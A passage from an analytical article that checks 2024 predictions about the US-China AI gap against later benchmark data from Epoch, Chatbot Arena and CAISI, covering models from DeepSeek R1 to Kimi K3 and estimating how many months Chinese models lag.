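China clearly caught up a great deal, but these figures make its gap with the US look smaller than it was. By then the best models answered most MMLU, MATH and HumanEval questions correctly, which left little room for a lead. Harder tests still showed a difference. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) collected figures in which o1 led R1 by one point on MMLU and by about four on the harder GPQA.

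The AI Index also reported that the American lead on Chatbot Arena fell from 9.26 per cent in January 2024 to 1.70 per cent in February 2025. Percentages make little sense for these ratings, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the percentages by nearly half without changing a single vote.

Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on security threats, lists the top ratings for each month. The last column below converts the difference in ratings into the share of votes that the American model should win against the Chinese one.

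| Month | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Difference | American share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, 1195 | Yi-34B, 1070 | 125 | 67% |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, 1260 | Qwen1.5-72B, 1153 | 107 | 65% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, 1289 | Yi-Large, 1238 | 51 | 57% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview, 1355 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1256 | 99 | 64% |
| October 2024 | o1-preview, 1336 | Yi-Lightning, 1286 | 50 | 57% |
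| December 2024 | Gemini (experimental), 1379 | DeepSeek-V3, 1315 | 64 | 59% |
| January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 1381 | DeepSeek-R1, 1357 | 24 | 53% |
| March 2025 | Grok 3, 1411 | DeepSeek-R1, 1362 | 49 | 57% |

The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed more in May 2024, with Yi-Large, than in any other month, including January 2025, with R1. After May, new Chinese models repeatedly narrowed the gap and new American ones widened it again. In March 2025 it was almost the same as ten months earlier. The AI Index ended its comparison in February, shortly after R1, when the gap was unusually small.

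From these ratings, Recorded Future concluded that Chinese models were usually three to six months behind. It put R1 less than three months behind because R1 had matched a model from September 2024. But R1 came out in January 2025, four months after that model, so the figure makes sense only if the gap is counted from November, when an experimental Gemini model passed the level R1 later reached.

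### R1 and the reasoning models

Reasoning models give the clearest test of the 2024 claims, because OpenAI introduced a new kind of model on a known date and Chinese companies had to follow. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. R1 scores 139.3 in Epoch's table and o1-preview scores 135.3, so DeepSeek had passed the preview.

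By Epoch's scores, R1 was slightly below the full o1, which scores 142.3. DeepSeek had claimed parity 34 days after developers could first use o1. The first Chinese model to match o1's score was an improved R1 released on 28 May 2025, more than five months after o1.

Chinese models took longer to catch up with the next step, o3. Developers got access to o3 on 16 April 2025, and at the end of that year Epoch wrote that no Chinese model had surpassed it. The lag was therefore at least eight months, or a year counting from OpenAI's announcement in December 2024. A Qwen model came within 1.5 points of o3 in July 2025, so the lag would be about three months if a gap that small counted as catching up.

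Each claim about the gap implies a date by which a Chinese model should have reached these two levels:

| Gap claimed in 2024 | Implied date for o1-preview's level | Implied date for o3's level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 years | September 2026 to September 2027 | April 2027 to April 2028 |
| 14 months | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| 6 to 9 months | March to June 2025 | October 2025 to January 2026 |
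| 5 months | February 2025 | September 2025 |
| none | September 2024 | April 2025 |
| What happened | January 2025 | not by the end of 2025, by Epoch's scores |

The estimate of a five-month lag was the most accurate for o1-preview but too short for o3. The estimate of two or three years was far too long for o1-preview and also too long for o3, since DeepSeek's V4 was clearly better than o3 by April 2026.

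R1 also came out when the gap was unusually small, so anyone who formed a view of China in the following weeks saw it at its most competitive. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were closest to the best closed ones around January 2025 and have since fallen further behind.

Lee was among those who revised their estimates after R1. In a Reuters interview that The Standard carried, he said China had previously been six to nine months behind "in everything". He now thought it was about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few specific areas, such as software for using a set of chips efficiently.

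### The claims one by one

The table compares each dated claim with the catch-up lag at two levels and the time since overtaken, all in months. The figures come from Epoch's scores, and the last two rows also use the Arena.

| Claim | Lag at the last level matched | Lag at the American frontier of the day | Time since overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, May: two or three years | 14 | 4 to 7 | 2 |
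| Aschenbrenner, June: over a year, "second tier" | 14 | 4 to 7 | 3 |
| Lee, September: six to nine months | 14 | 3 to 6 | 6 |
| Lee, October: five months | 3 to 5 | 4 | 1 to 2 |
| Schmidt, November: "caught up" or very close | 3 to 5 | 4 | 2 to 3 |

In the first three rows of the middle column, the lower number is the time until Qwen2.5-72B, which was about level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The higher number is the time until DeepSeek-V3, which was clearly better. The table leaves out the May version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro because Epoch's newer edition gives it the score of the much better September version.

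Schmidt's estimate in May of a two- or three-year gap was too long by every measure, and so was Tsai's of at least two years. Read most charitably, Schmidt, who stressed China's shortage of chips, meant a gap in computing power. But even Xu's tenfold gap comes to only about 1.7 years if the leader's computing power grows fourfold each year.

Aschenbrenner was right that China had taken over a year to reach GPT-4's level. His ranking of Chinese companies as "second tier" was only slightly harsh. V2 scores six points more than Llama 3 70B, Meta's best model at the time, and three points less than GPT-4o. Seven weeks later Meta released Llama 3.1 405B and moved ahead of the Chinese models again, so the ranking was fair over the whole summer. But his figure of fourteen months was a poor guide to China's next step, which took about half as long or less.

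Lee's September estimate of six to nine months holds up best as a general description. It matches the time-since-overtaken measure for when he spoke, and Epoch's later average of seven months falls within it. It was somewhat too long for o1-preview, which OpenAI released at about the same time.

Lee's October figure of five months was correct for the comparison he made, between Yi-Lightning and the first GPT-4o on Chatbot Arena. It was also close to the 4.3 months DeepSeek took to match o1-preview, though Lee had no way of knowing this.

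Schmidt said in November that China had caught up or was "very close behind". It had not caught up. The best Chinese model in Epoch's table was then six or seven points behind the best American one, and Arena users would have preferred the leading American model in 61 per cent of votes. "Very close behind" was reasonable if four months counts as close. R1, which appeared about two months later, supported his assessment better than the two models he had cited.

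Liu's limit of a year and a half also held, at least by Epoch's calculation. The commission's claim of "neck and neck" can't be checked because it covered many technologies, and Altman and Amodei gave no figure.

### Predictions about direction

Those who expected the United States to stay ahead were right, including Shao and, in May, Schmidt, although the lead was much smaller than Schmidt thought would last. Lee was more exact in October, when he thought that keeping the gap at about six months would be a good result for China. Most later estimates are within a few months of that. Altman predicted only that the lead was not guaranteed, which almost any outcome would confirm.

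Aschenbrenner's prediction about theft is harder to judge. He expected the key breakthroughs to leak within 24 months, by June 2026, and the American lead had not disappeared by then. Perhaps Chinese companies didn't get the secrets, or got them but lacked the chips to use them, or perhaps American security improved enough. Public evidence can't show which explanation is right, because anyone who stole a method would have good reason to present it as their own invention. Wang's similar warning about security is hard to judge for the same reason.

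Most of the copying that did become visible was distillation, which needs only access to a model's answers, so better protection of weights and secrets doesn't stop it. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic has reported several times that it traced large-scale distillation of its models to Chinese companies. scaling01 admits that nobody knows how much this has helped them. Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on one popular index since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could be the reason, but it could also be that following is easier than leading, or that the companies trained for the tests in that index.

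Aschenbrenner also expected the Chinese state to mobilise once it took AGI seriously. Recorded Future judged in May 2025 that Chinese government bodies together probably spent more on AI than American federal and state governments, but that private investment in the United States was vastly larger. It also thought China's rules slowed companies trying to release products to the public. China has a substantial industrial policy for AI, most of it under a 2017 plan, but this is far from the national effort Aschenbrenner described. He gave no firm date for the mobilisation, so it could still happen. A survey of public spending would also miss a secret programme.

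### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and estimated that it was three to six months behind the best American models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, put V4 Pro about eight months behind, at the level of GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI found V4 nearly as good as the top American models in mathematics but weaker in abstract reasoning, software development and cybersecurity.

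CAISI reported that the gap was widening, while the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. The Decoder warns that CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

Much of the difference between DeepSeek's three to six months and CAISI's eight could come from the choice of measure. If CAISI is right that V4 is as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the catch-up lag is eight and a half months. But in Epoch's table, no American model beat GPT-5 by more than a point until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the time since GPT-5 was overtaken is five months, which is within DeepSeek's range.

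In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 test either image tasks or agentic tasks, in which the model carries out a series of actions. None tests cybersecurity or long texts, and none is a serious test of advanced mathematics. On Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below a seven-month-old American model.

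K3 had no official ECI when scaling01 wrote, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one of 155.5 from the published results. That puts K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The two ends of this range are the time since overtaken and the catch-up lag. The two measures differed by a year for V2 in May 2024 but by less than a month for K3, because American companies now release better models so often that none holds the record for long.

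The main estimates since R1 are:

| Date | Estimate by | Months behind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| after R1, 2025 | Lee | about 3 in some core technologies | his own judgement |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | 3 to 6 | votes on Chatbot Arena |
| autumn 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 on average | ECI, open-weight models from any country |
| end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 on average since 2023 | ECI, Chinese models |
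| spring 2026 | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 | its own assessment of V4 |
| spring 2026 | CAISI | about 8 | its own tests of V4, some of them private |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6, or 8 to 10 | public tests, or private tests |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 | estimated ECI of Kimi K3 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Artificial Analysis index for Kimi K3 |

The two Epoch averages differ partly because Meta's Llama models are open-weight but not Chinese. The two figures for K3 differ because of what each index contains. Short programming problems and tasks for agents make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese companies are strong in both. The ECI gives a model credit according to the estimated difficulty of each test. If recent trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never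 on the ECI.

### Public and private tests

*How far behind are open models?* offers another reason for the spread. It uses nine benchmarks whose questions are public and eight whose questions are wholly or mostly secret. For each benchmark, it sets a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open-weight model doing the same. This gives about 110 measurements of the lag.

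In 2026 open-weight models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The researchers suspect that developers of open-weight models leave some public test questions in their training data, or train specifically for the kinds of task in well-known benchmarks. They repeated the analysis with only Chinese models and got much the same result from July 2024 onwards. Before that, the Chinese lag was notably longer, because the leading open models were Meta's.

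Some of the extra lag on private tests may not be real. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside companies, which sometimes run them badly. OpenAI has access to most of the FrontierMath problems, which could raise its scores. Closed models may also reach a threshold early by luck, since testers usually try more of them. But the researchers think the gap in practical work is probably longer than on any of these tests, because the large American companies have more business customers and get more feedback from them.

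Nearly all the Chinese scores available in 2024 came from public tests or from votes on the Arena. If public tests understated the gap then as much as they do now, a five-month lag would have been about nine months on questions the developers had never seen, which is still much less than two years. But nobody can check this properly, because some of the 2023 and 2024 scores in the analysis are the companies' own.

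### How long the next step might take

These figures cover levels that China has already reached, and the estimates are longer for the current frontier, which matters most to Aschenbrenner's argument about using up a lead. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. scaling01 extends the trends in ECI scores and expects a Chinese model to match it after 11 months. The trends of the two fastest Chinese companies suggest just under nine months, with a range of roughly six and a half to twelve and a half. Liang's reported figure of 12 to 18 months is less surprising if he too meant the time needed to match the best American models of the day.

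Anthropic's employees had been using a version of Mythos Preview since February. Counting from then adds about six weeks to each of scaling01's lags.
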